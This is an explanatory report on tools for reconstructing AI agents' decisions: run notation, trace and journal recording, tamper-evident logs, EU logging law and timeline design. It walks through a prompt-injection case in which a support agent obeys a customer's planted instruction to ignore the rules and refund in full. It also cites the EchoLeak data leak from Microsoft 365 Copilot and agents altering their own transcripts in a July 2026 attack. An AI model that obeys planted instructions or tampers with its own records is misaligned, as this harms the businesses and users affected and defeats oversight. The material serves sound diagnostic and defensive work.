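# Tools for reconstructing AI agents' decisions with timelines, decision trees and counterfactual analysis

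## Agents, runs and the three questions a reconstruction answers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, chooses actions one after another and ordinary software carries them out. The actions range from opening a file to paying out money. Reconstructing an agent's decisions means working out afterwards what it did, what else it could have done, and which choice led to the result.

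Long records make reconstruction harder. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent working on a reported software fault often takes more than 40 steps. They describe runs of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible only at step 50, when many later decisions already depend on it. An agent can also fail without an error message, carry on to the end and report success, whereas a conventional program tends to stop with an error message where it fails.

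### How an agent works

Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, programmers code the path through the steps in advance, while in an agent, the model directs the process and picks its own tools as it goes. Willison (2025) quotes a shorter definition that Hannah Moran of Anthropic gave at a workshop: "Agents are models using tools in a loop".

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness (other writers say scaffold or runtime), first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and permissions, and the user's request. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it,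 appends both the request and the output to the prompt, and queries the model again.

In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model first outputs a command to print the file. The next prompt is the old prompt, unchanged, followed by the model's reasoning item, the command and the file's contents.

Reconstruction is feasible because Codex keeps every request self-contained, so the prompt for step 30 has to include the history that bears on the choice at that step. Anyone who has that exact prompt has the information the model was given. Two things complicate this in practice. First, a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list. The log of the whole conversation then contains material that was no longer in the model's prompt. Second,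 outsiders can't read parts of the prompt, because Codex sends the reasoning back to the model in encrypted form, next to a readable summary.

The prompt is only part of the system. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) separates the history visible to the model, the runtime that turns the model's output into an action, and the state of the environment that the action may change. A fault can occur in any of the three. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not receive all the error messages from the terminal. Someone who looked only at the agent's choices would wrongly attribute the failure to carelessness.

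The environment also matters when judging a run's result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript (the stored record of a run) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

### Notation for a run

A run is one complete execution of an agent on a task, from the first instruction to the final outcome. Many papers say trajectory instead. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, writes it like this:

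τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

The starting state s₀ holds the instructions, the tool descriptions and any opening message. Each aₖ is an action and each oₖ is its result, which papers usually call an observation. An action and its result together make one step. The last item, y, is an outcome score between 0 and 1, computed by a function that the investigator supplies. Failure scores 0, success scores 1, and partial credit falls in between.

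A second formula describes how each action comes about. In the version that *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) gives, lightly adapted to the same symbols, it reads:

aₖ ∼ π( · | s₀, (a₁, o₁), …, (aₖ₋₁, oₖ₋₁))

The letter π stands for the agent's policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next action, given the start and all the steps so far. The sign ∼ means "drawn from", so the same agent with the same history can act differently on a second try. This randomness causes much of the difficulty in later analysis. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* defines the policy as belonging to the model and the harness together, so a team that updates its harness and keeps its model has, strictly, a new agent.

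The notation has no separate symbol for environment state, meaning the files, databases and sent messages outside the model. The agent learns about this state only through the results oₖ, but the score y often depends on it directly. Restarting an agent partway through a run requires rebuilding both this state and the history.

### A refund that should not have gone out

Shah sketches a customer-support agent that pays a refund because a customer's message told it to. Spread over five steps, with a shop whose rules do not allow a refund on this order, the run looks like this:

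| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the customer's message | The text, which includes an instruction to ignore the rules and refund in full |
| 2 | Look up the order | The order record, which does not qualify for a refund |
| 3 | Decide on a full refund and note the decision | The note becomes part of the history |
| 4 | Call the refund tool | The payment goes through |
| 5 | Write to the customer | A polite confirmation goes out |

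Prompt injection is an attack that plants an instruction in material an agent will read. Let y be 0 if the shop's database ends up with a refund that the rules forbid, as it does in this run, and 1 otherwise.

That choice of score affects whether an investigator notices a problem. For a support agent that handles refunds, Anthropic sketches a test that checks whether the agent verified the customer's identity, whether the refund was at or below 100, whether the ticket was resolved, and whether the agent showed empathy. The refund above might do well on empathy and on resolving the ticket, so an investigator who scored only those two could miss the problem.

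Anyone who reads the table backwards from the damage stops at step 4, where the refund is paid. Shah calls this a category error, because the call only carries out what the agent decided in step 3. If someone restarts the agent just before step 4, with the note "refund in full" already in its history, it will very probably call the refund tool again. Restarting it just before step 3 leaves the decision open, so some of the new attempts may well end in a refusal.

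Blocking the call at step 4 would also have kept the money in the shop, and a shop may want such a block. So more than one step meets the test "would a change at this step have changed the outcome?" The usual remedy is to define the decisive step as the earliest step whose correction alone would have changed the outcome. The agent was right to open the message at step 1 and to look up the order at step 2, so the decisive step is step 3.

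The planted instruction is not a candidate under this definition because it is part of o₁, not something the agent did. But any sensible account of the incident would include it. Ezell and colleagues include it by sorting causes into system factors (here, a harness that did not filter the message), contextual factors (the message) and cognitive errors (the decision at step 3). They use "cognitive errors" to mean observable flaws in how an agent takes in information, decides or acts. One incident can have all three kinds of cause, and different people can act on each.

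### What happened, what else was open, what would have happened otherwise

The simplest question about the refund is what happened and in what order. You can answer it with a timeline, which takes a complete, timestamped transcript and a database check to confirm that the payment went through. Drawing one up doesn't require understanding the agent.

Working out what else the agent could have done takes more evidence. At step 3 it might have refused, asked for proof of a fault, or passed the case to a human. Such alternatives, mapped for every step, form a decision tree, and the run is a single path through it. The transcript contains that path and little of the rest. The tool list and the permissions show which actions were technically possible, but not which were live, meaning that there was a real chance the agent would take them. At step 4 the agent had the same tools as at step 3, but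 hardly any alternative was still live because the decision was already in its history. To find out which options were live, an investigator can look for them in the reasoning text that the model wrote before acting, though Ezell and colleagues warn that this text does not always match the reasoning behind the action. The investigator can also give the same model the same history many times and count how often it takes each action.

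The counterfactual question is whether the shop would have kept its money if the planted sentence had been missing, or if the agent had asked a human at step 3. No log contains the answer, because those runs never took place.

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions in causal inference into three levels, seeing, doing and imagining, and holds that observation alone cannot answer questions about doing. It gives the example of a shop that cannot tell from past sales figures how a new price would affect sales, because customers will react to the new price. Similarly, changing one message in an agent's run may change every later step. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models of a standard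 type, data from watching a system do not determine what would happen if someone intervened in it.

These levels do not correspond exactly to the timeline, tree and counterfactual. An investigator can work out part of the tree from the agent's tool list without any causal knowledge, but the probability of each branch depends on the agent's policy. The levels do explain why a better log is never enough for the counterfactual, which requires the investigator to re-run the agent with something changed or trust a model of how it would have behaved.

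Re-running a case once can also mislead, because the ∼ in the formula means that the same input can produce different results. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75 percent chance of success on each attempt will succeed three times in a row only about 42 percent of the time. Suppose the refund agent handles messages like this one correctly 75 percent of the time, and the run in the table was one of the failures. An engineer rewrites the instructions, re-runs the case once and gets the right result, but the old instructions also had a 75 percent chance of producing it. To find out whether the change helped, the engineer needs to re-run the case many times with each set of instructions and compare the success rates.

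Few of the methods for reconstructing an agent's decisions are new. Restarting an agent partway through a run is modeled on record-and-replay debuggers, which store every unpredictable input to a program so that a programmer can run the same failure again. The practice of recording which data and operations produced a result comes from computational science, where researchers needed it to reproduce one another's results. Researchers explaining game-playing agents developed ways to lay out the moves an agent considered. They also adapted to those agents' decisions the after-action review, a structured debriefing method that the US Army developed for its training exercises.

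### A fix or a finding

How much of this evidence someone needs depends on what they want it for. An engineer wants to stop the failure. Huo and colleagues consider a diagnosis complete only when it has led to a fix, either by correcting the run in progress or by keeping the agent from repeating the mistake. *CausalFlow* (2026) automates a version of this. It changes individual steps of a failed run, re-executes everything after them, and looks for the smallest change that makes the run succeed. The method repaired a substantial share of failed runs in tests on mathematical reasoning, program writing, web-based question answering and medical browsing, without regenerating them from the start.

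For this purpose, it matters most that the repair works. If the shop requires human approval for every refund, the money is safe even if no one learns why the agent obeyed the message. The engineer can be wrong about the cause without harm, at least until the same weakness affects how the agent uses another tool.

An auditor cannot, because other people will rely on the auditor's statement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It is about audits of whole AI companies, but its central idea also applies to single runs. It proposes four levels of assurance. Higher levels cost more because the auditor takes less on trust and verifies more directly, with the eventual aim of ruling out deception as well as error. For the refund, a low level might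 mean accepting the shop's transcript as it stands, while a high level would mean checking that nobody had edited it.

Financial auditors have had longer to work out what "others can check" requires. PCAOB's *AS 1215*, a documentation standard from the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, calls for records from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit can understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. This wording is from the version that takes effect on December 15, 2026. Auditors must also keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusion. If the records are missing, an oral explanation alone is not persuasive evidence that the work was done. An agent's own explanation of why it paid the refund, requested afterward, should carry no more weight.

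The gap between the two aims is widest for outside auditors. Developers have the logs, the system and the means to re-run it, but Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Outsiders need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools. To re-run the incident, they also need the exact model version, the settings and access to the model.

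Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show what happens without these. Copilot is an assistant with access to a user's email, and a message with hidden instructions could lead it to reveal private information, much as the customer's message led the support agent to pay. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability after researchers reported it. The public notices describe what happened but not why Copilot complied. It may have failed to tell the hidden command from a request by its user, or it may have told them apart and obeyed anyway. These faults probably need different repairs. To decide between them, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning text and the change log of the defences.

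## Recording a run so that it can be reconstructed and trusted

Much of the evidence missing from the EchoLeak notices exists only while an agent is running. A prompt stays in memory for a few seconds while the model processes it, and investigators will never see it unless the system writes it to disk in that time. Teams therefore have to choose what to record before they know what will go wrong.

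Huo and colleagues find four kinds of information in each step: the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action actually taken, and the result. Proposed and executed actions should have separate entries because a harness can block a tool call, correct it or retry it. These records describe the agent's behavior, but to explain that behavior or re-run the agent, an investigator also needs to know the conditions under which it acted.

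| What to store | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| The exact input to the model, after any shortening or summarizing | Did the agent have the fact that it seems to have ignored? |
| Model version, harness version and sampling settings | Would the same agent do this again, and how often? |
| Reasoning text | Which options did the model mention before it acted? |
| Tool arguments and raw results | What exactly did the agent ask for, and what came back? |
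| Start and end times | Did the agent act before or after a warning arrived? |
| Links from each step to the step or agent that started it | Which agent gave the instruction? |
| Human approvals | Did a person agree to this, and what did that person see? |
| Snapshots of the environment | What did the files and databases contain just before the step? |

The exact input matters because a log of the whole conversation can include material that the harness had already dropped from the prompt, as with Codex. If the support agent's harness had dropped the order record before step 3, an investigator reading such a log would conclude that the agent had ignored the record. The shop would then rewrite the agent's instructions instead of fixing the harness.

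The model name in a request may be an alias that the provider can later point at a newer model. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, a study of which records are good enough for diagnosis, Zhu and Pu (2026) compared the model name each service returned with the name they had requested. They had to drop GLM-5.2 because the returned identity varied between requests. A record should therefore include both names. It should also include sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

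On human approvals, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. It asks for the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For the refund, the shop should also keep the approval screen as the reviewer saw it, because what they approved depends on whether they saw the customer's message or only an order number and an amount.

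Snapshots take up the most storage, so teams can limit them to just before steps that change something. Even a full disk copy can lack things needed for a restart, such as the state of random-number generators.

### Traces and spans

Software engineers had a format for such records before agents existed. When a request passes through many services, each service writes a span, which is an entry with a start time, an end time and a pointer to the span that started it. The spans of one request form a trace, which software can display as a tree.

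OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines how programs produce and export traces. Its semantic conventions set the names of spans and their attributes, so that one company's software can read traces from another's. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names a model call by its operation and model, such as "chat" followed by the model's name. Honeycomb, which sells software for viewing traces, lists other operations, including `invoke_agent` for a call to an agent and `execute_tool` for a tool call. It also requires a conversation identifier on every span so that it can group spans by conversation.

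With invented times, a trace of the refund run might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Seconds | Name | Content worth storing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.0–13.0 | `invoke_agent refund_support` | Instructions, conversation identifier |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1–1.2 | `chat model-x` | Request to open the message |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2–1.3 | `execute_tool read_message` | The text, with the planted instruction |
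| 4 | 1 | 1.4–2.6 | `chat model-x` | Request to look up the order |
| 5 | 1 | 2.6–2.9 | `execute_tool look_up_order` | The order does not qualify |
| 6 | 1 | 3.0–6.8 | `chat model-x` | Decision to refund in full |
| 7 | 1 | 6.8–6.9 | `execute_tool add_note` | The note "refund in full" |
| 8 | 1 | 7.0–8.1 | `chat model-x` | Request to pay |
| 9 | 1 | 8.1–9.9 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | The payment goes through |
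| 10 | 1 | 10.0–12.9 | `chat model-x` | Confirmation to the customer |

The decisive step, step 3, consists of spans 6 and 7. Without the last column, span 6 looks much like spans 2, 4 and 8, which have the same name and parent. None of the ten spans has an error status, because every tool carried out the agent's call.

The parent column doesn't show where an idea came from. Spans 2 to 10 all point to span 1 because the agent's loop started all of them. The planted instruction arrived in span 3 and led to the decision in span 6, but no pointer connects the two. An investigator can establish the connection only by finding the customer's text in the stored input of span 6. The problem grows when there are several agents. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) notes how hard attribution becomes when logs contain the surface exchanges between agents but not the flow of information. It proposes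 building traceability into text generation so that investigators can work out which agent contributed what.

The conventions are not yet stable. OpenTelemetry gives both the page on model calls and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* the status "Development". Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by August 21. According to Greptime's (2026) timeline, version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 split the agent span into two kinds and required a tool span's name to include the tool's name.

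A search for the old attribute will therefore miss newer traces. Under OpenTelemetry's transition plan, existing instrumentation also keeps its old version of the conventions by default, so two services in one company may use different names for the same thing. Anyone who expects to read a trace years later should store the version of the conventions with it.

### What an incomplete record costs

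*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a fuller record helps someone find the cause of a failure. Who&When, an earlier collection of 184 failed runs, contains only what the agents wrote. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21 percent of those runs, developers could not reliably find the cause from such a log.

The TraceElephant benchmark consists of the 220 failed runs among 380 collected from three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, Magentic-One uses an orchestrator to direct a fixed team, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software.

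To record the runs, the researchers put a proxy between each system and its model. The proxy stores every request, forwards it to the model, then stores the response and returns it to the system. This requires no change to the agents' code. Each step's entry holds the agent's name, its complete input, its output and, where the proxy can observe them, the tool's arguments and results. Each run also comes with metadata (the prompts, the list of tools, the system's design and code) and an environment for rerunning the system.

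Three people with experience of debugging such systems then labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step, which they took to be the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent made an error and a second agent that should have caught it did not, the missed check was the decisive step. Even with full records, the labeling was difficult. In the first round, the annotators' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

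The researchers then gave a language model, GPT-4o, tools for moving around in the record and had it look for the agent and the step. They also gave it the correct answer to the task or the test results.

| Record available to the model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Everything except the metadata | 57% | 23% |
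| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record, plus re-runs | 67% | 33% |

Chen and colleagues report that full records improved the model's accuracy at naming the right step from 17 to 30 percent, a relative gain of up to 76 percent. Even with the full record, the model named the wrong step in more than two thirds of the runs. When it wasn't given the correct answer to the task, its accuracy fell to 26 percent.

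The re-runs added much less. In this method, the model names up to three suspect steps and describes what should have happened at each. The system replays the run up to a suspect step, alters the input there to steer the agent away from the mistake, and observes the next three steps. It then stops, so the re-run doesn't show whether the task would have succeeded. The method got about six more of the 220 runs right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence for storing inputs, but it leaves open how much a reproducible environment would help investigators who used it more fully.

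Zhu and Pu gave 218 of the same runs to five models newer than GPT-4o, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the decisive step in 10 to 24 percent of cases, and in none when Zhu and Pu blanked out the content of the messages and tool calls. The scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's because Zhu and Pu cut the middle out of long requests.

Their own benchmark isolates the effect of each field. A program generated 312 runs in which a chain of components has to update one record, such as a ticket or an order. In 216 of them, an early component picks a valid reference to the wrong record. Every later step works as designed, so a tool updates the wrong record and a final check reports the mismatch. Given the full run record, the five models found the origin of the error in 34 to 97 percent of the faulty runs.

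Zhu and Pu then cut the same runs down to the fields that correspond directly to OpenTelemetry's general conventions. The models still detected nearly every failure, but found its origin in at most 0.5 percent of cases. In 99 percent of their answers, they blamed the update of the wrong record, which is the same mistake as blaming the refund on step 4. OpenTelemetry's conventions also cover message content, so a team that stores it keeps more information than these reduced runs contained. But the result is a good reason to check that the trace includes prompts and outputs.

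Removing only the content of the decision reduced accuracy to zero for every model. Removing the table that links references to records left accuracy between 9 and 66 percent. When Zhu and Pu removed the tool inputs and state changes, four of the five models did as well as before or better, perhaps because there was less downstream detail to distract them. A record still needs tool results. The fault in these artificial runs always lay in a choice that the record spelled out, but in the refund run the trouble arrived in a tool result.

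A model may also give a definite answer when the record is incomplete. Zhu and Pu built pairs of runs that had different origins but looked identical in the visible record, and told the models to answer "insufficient evidence" in such cases. When the record was very sparse, every model declined to name an origin. When it was rich but still ambiguous, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5 percent of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in every case. Telling the models to rule out rival origins before answering helped the two GPT models and Claude, but made no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Qwen 3.7 Max.

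### Logs and journals

An ordinary log contains only the messages its programmers chose to write. For step 4, it might contain the line "refund issued for order 4711" but no record that the same call also changed the customer's credit balance.

An append-only journal of state changes is stricter, because no change takes effect until the journal has an entry describing it, and nobody edits or deletes old entries. The journal records the refund as a change from 0 to 80 in a particular field of a particular order, with the time and the step's identifier. If the shop later reverses the payment, the reversal is a new entry and the old one stays.

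This rule makes it possible to rebuild the past. If sₖ is the state after entry eₖ, then

sₖ = apply(sₖ₋₁, eₖ)

An investigator starts from an earlier snapshot, applies the journal entries in order and stops just before the step in question. The shop needs only occasional snapshots because the journal records every change between them. This method is unreliable with an ordinary log, which may omit some changes.

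A journal covers only the state whose changes pass through it. The shop can keep one for its own database, but not for the payment provider's accounts or a website the agent visited, so for those it has to store what the agent received. Reading changes no state, so a pure journal of state changes would have no entry for the agent opening the customer's message. The practical answer is to keep a trace of what the agent read and decided and a journal of what changed, with the same step identifiers in both. Huo and colleagues add that reproducing a failure requires controlling, replaying or at least logging the random elements in a run, and that current testing frameworks offer little support for this.

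### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Full capture can use more storage than expected, because each prompt repeats the history before it. In a run of 40 steps that each add 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the last prompt is 100,000 tokens long. All 40 prompts together come to 2,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2,050,000 tokens, or about 8 megabytes at four characters per token.

One run of that size costs almost nothing to store, but a million runs a day produce 8 terabytes. A team can avoid most of this storage by saving each message and tool result once and keeping an ordered list of the items in each step's prompt. When the harness replaces old history with a summary, the summary is saved as another item. This takes about a twentieth of the space and still preserves the exact input to every step.

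It is safer to keep full records of every run for a limited time, and to keep the records of runs that moved money or deleted data for longer. Keeping full records only for runs that ended in an error would save storage, but it would have discarded the refund run, in which every call succeeded.

Reading the records takes more work than storing them. Huo and colleagues mention long tasks with more than 100,000 tokens, most of which are irrelevant to any particular failure. The usual remedy is to condense the record, which is sensible as long as investigators can still consult the original, because with only the condensed version they depend on someone else's judgment about what was relevant.

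Privacy is a more serious objection to full capture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step inputs and outputs can expose private information and proprietary logic. They ran their agents only on public tasks, in a browser without personal profiles or cookies. Before releasing the traces, they filtered out file paths and possible personal identifiers and inspected every trace by hand. A shop can't do the same, because its agent works on real customers' messages. It also can't blank out all content, because diagnosis suffered badly when Zhu and Pu did so.

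A workable compromise is to store the trace separately from the content. The trace holds names, times, links and a hash of each text, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text that in practice changes whenever the text does. The texts themselves are encrypted in another store that few people can open. If each customer's texts have their own encryption key, the shop can make one customer's texts unreadable by destroying that key, and the trace stays intact.

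Hashes can also help when a vendor won't show an auditor its prompts and tool definitions because they are commercial secrets. The vendor may still agree to hand over their hashes every day. If it later discloses a prompt in a dispute, the auditor can compute the prompt's hash and confirm that it is the text from that day. If the model's provider has encrypted the reasoning, a hash can show only that the encrypted block is unchanged, and the auditor still can't read it.

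### Making the record trustworthy

A complete record proves little if the agent, or someone with an interest in the outcome, could have changed it. Agents altered some of their own transcripts in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

The basic protection is to have a component outside the agent's control write the record to storage that the agent has no permission to write to. The recording proxy in TraceElephant partly does this because it runs separately from the agents. But such a proxy handles only the traffic between the harness and the model. It stores the tool result that the harness put into the next prompt, which may differ from what the tool returned, so the component that executes the tools needs to keep its own record. Even then, an action that reaches the environment by another route is not recorded, and the people who administer the recorder still control it.

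A hash chain makes later changes detectable. The writer computes a hash for each entry rₖ from the entry together with the previous hash:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ rₖ)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. In the refund trace, h₆ depends on spans 1 to 6 and h₁₀ on all ten. If anyone later changes the stored decision in span 6, recomputing the chain gives a different h₁₀. An outside party who kept the original h₁₀, a string of perhaps 64 characters, can detect a change anywhere in the run.

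This protection depends on that outside copy. If the chain exists only on the company's own servers, an auditor has to trust that the company hasn't replaced the whole chain. Entries written after the last hash went out have no protection yet, so the writer should send hashes at short intervals. An auditor also can't use the chain to tell whether an entry was true when the recorder stored it.

To show where each entry came from, the writer signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this text. It doesn't show that the text is correct or complete, or that only the rightful holder had the key. Some schemes regularly replace the key and destroy the old one, so that someone who steals the current key can't use it to forge earlier entries.

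Checks against outside systems can catch what a chain or a signature can't. The payment provider has its own record of the refund, and the mail server has one of the confirmation to the customer. The agent can't edit either record, so if both match the trace, that is strong evidence that both actions took place. If the payment provider has a record of a payment that isn't in the trace, the trace is incomplete. But only actions that affect outside systems can be checked this way. The payment provider has no record of why the agent issued the refund, and no outside system can confirm what was in the prompt at step 3 unless the model's provider kept a copy.

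### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and systems covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the laws on medical devices. An agent that decides on loans to individuals would probably be covered, but a shop's refund agent probably would not.

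Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation in use. The article specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result.

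For everything else, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, as a guide by the aai-institute points out. A log without the exact prompts and reasoning text might therefore comply with the Act but be useless for finding a decisive step. The Commission is to issue guidelines on Article 12, which may narrow this gap.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Providers are the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* text sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the system. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law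 already requires of them.

Both duties cover only logs that the company controls. A bank that rents an agent from a vendor may not control the prompts or the model provider's records, so the contract should specify the bank's access to them.

None of these duties applies yet. They start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems, under an amending regulation signed on July 8, 2026 and published on EUR-Lex. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

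The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents that the office considers necessary for assessing compliance. This power may matter more to investigators than the six-month minimum. It covers, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

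Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, sets out capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on June 5 that the standard was still at the final-draft stage.

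A European draft, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier stage of public enquiry. The German engineering association VDE says the draft refers to the ISO/IEC standard and has companies use risk management to identify which events to log. The European draft is the one that matters legally because, once the EU adopts it as a harmonized standard, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act.

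## Showing a run as a timeline

The refund run left only ten spans, but coding agents leave far more. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites a study in which the average run was between 23,000 and 1.2 million tokens long, depending on the agent. A timeline is a sensible place to start reading a record of that size. It lists a run's events in the order they happened, so that a reader can find the part to examine more closely.

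### Units, order and lanes

The designer of a timeline first decides what each mark stands for. One mark per token would help only with questions about cost. One mark per model call or tool call gives roughly the ten spans of the refund trace. One per turn, which is a model response together with the tool calls it triggers, gives five. A mark can also stand for a phase, which is a longer stretch of work with a single purpose. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) sorts the steps of coding agents into six phases: understanding, planning, implementing, debugging, validating and reporting.

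Large units can hide the decisive step. Dividing the refund run into two phases, finding out and acting, puts the decision at step 3 and the payment at step 4 in the same block. A timeline is more useful if the reader can open a large unit and see the small ones inside. VibeTrace, which Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) present in *From Watching to Steering*, splits a long run into cards, one for each subtask or sub-agent, and each card contains the individual actions.

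The next choice is what horizontal distance means. On a clock-time axis, a bar's width shows how long an event took, which makes delays easy to find but important short events easy to miss. Adding the note "refund in full" put the decision into the agent's history, but it took a tenth of a second out of 13, so its bar would take up less than one percent of the width. Spacing events equally in sequence gives each one the same room but hides the waits. For large collections, designers can also stretch or shrink each run to a common length. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent by Launching a Wild Code* (2026) uses such a normalized timeline to compare phases and loops across 408 runs, too many to read closely.

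Trace viewers usually indent a tool call under the span that started it. As the refund trace showed, this indentation records which program started which, not where an idea came from. When several agents work together, a timeline can give each one its own lane and show messages as arrows between lanes.

### When clocks are missing or disagree

Events in different lanes may come from different machines, whose clocks may not be synchronized. In an example from *Opentelemetry* (Paice, 2026), a transaction took 56.5 milliseconds, but Jaeger, an open-source trace viewer, showed it taking more than 26 seconds because the mainframe's clock was about 26 seconds off. If an event has no timestamp, Honeycomb uses the time it received the event, which can put spans in the wrong order (Honeycomb, *Spans in a trace appear out of order or have strange time offsets*).

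Jaeger can repair some of this from the parent links. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, a child span should not start before its parent or end after it. If one does, Jaeger shifts the child's times. It does not correct times between spans from the same host and, according to pkg.go.dev, skips any correction above a set maximum, which Paice put at 30 seconds.

The correction is a guess, because a parent can start a task and finish without waiting for it. A user of Debezium, which streams changes out of databases, reported a span that always had a duration of 0 after automatic adjustment instead of the expected 287 milliseconds or so. Investigators should therefore keep the original timestamps next to the corrected ones. According to DaoCloud's *Clock offset in trace data*, a clock offset distorts the displayed times but does not affect which service called which.

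Links of this kind can order many events without a clock. Leslie Lamport worked out the theory in a 1978 paper, *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events in a distributed system*. Event A happened before event B if both belong to the same process and A came first, if A is the sending of a message and B is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from A to B. This gives only a partial order, because some pairs of events have no chain between them.

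A vector clock makes the order easy to compute. Each agent keeps a list of counters, one for every agent. It adds 1 to its own counter at each event and attaches the list to every message it sends. An agent that receives a message takes the larger value in each position and then adds 1 to its own counter. For two events e and f with lists V(e) and V(f):

e happened before f if V(e) ≤ V(f) in every position and V(e) ≠ V(f)

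If neither of two events happened before the other, they are concurrent. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) treats detecting such pairs as the main advantage of vector clocks.

Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, applies them to agents that review a change to a program. One agent runs tests, and another, the committer, decides whether to merge the change. With only these two agents and invented times, the example looks like this:

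| Clock time | Agent | Event | Vector clock (tester, committer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Tester | Reports that the tests passed | (1, 0) |
| 10:00:01 | Committer | Receives the pass | (1, 1) |
| 10:00:04 | Tester | Reports that a later test failed | (2, 0) |
| 10:00:05 | Committer | Merges the change | (1, 2) |
| 10:00:07 | Committer | Receives the failure | (2, 3) |

The committer had not received the test failure when it merged, even though the failure came one second earlier by clock time. The failure's vector clock is (2, 0) and the merge's is (1, 2). Since each is larger in one position, the two events are concurrent. The committer decided correctly based on what it had received. If the merge was a mistake, the workflow needs fixing, for example by making the committer wait until all tests have finished.

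A vector clock shows only what reached an agent. The harness may have dropped a message after it arrived but before the agent made its decision, so the exact prompt is better evidence of what the agent saw. The agents also have to maintain the clock's counters while they run. If they didn't, an investigator has to match sent and received messages by their content or rebuild missing times, as the evaluation group METR did when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

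### Designs for different questions

Kawamoto, Higo and Kula (2026), in *Agent ATO*, designed a timeline to show how a coding agent works. Their tool reads the log of a coding agent called Pi and draws one small rectangle per turn, from left to right, without showing how long each turn took. Below this row are four copies, one each for discovery, reading, writing and execution. In each copy, turns of that kind are colored and the others are gray. A graph at the bottom, aligned with the same turns, separates the tokens the model wrote from those that tools returned.

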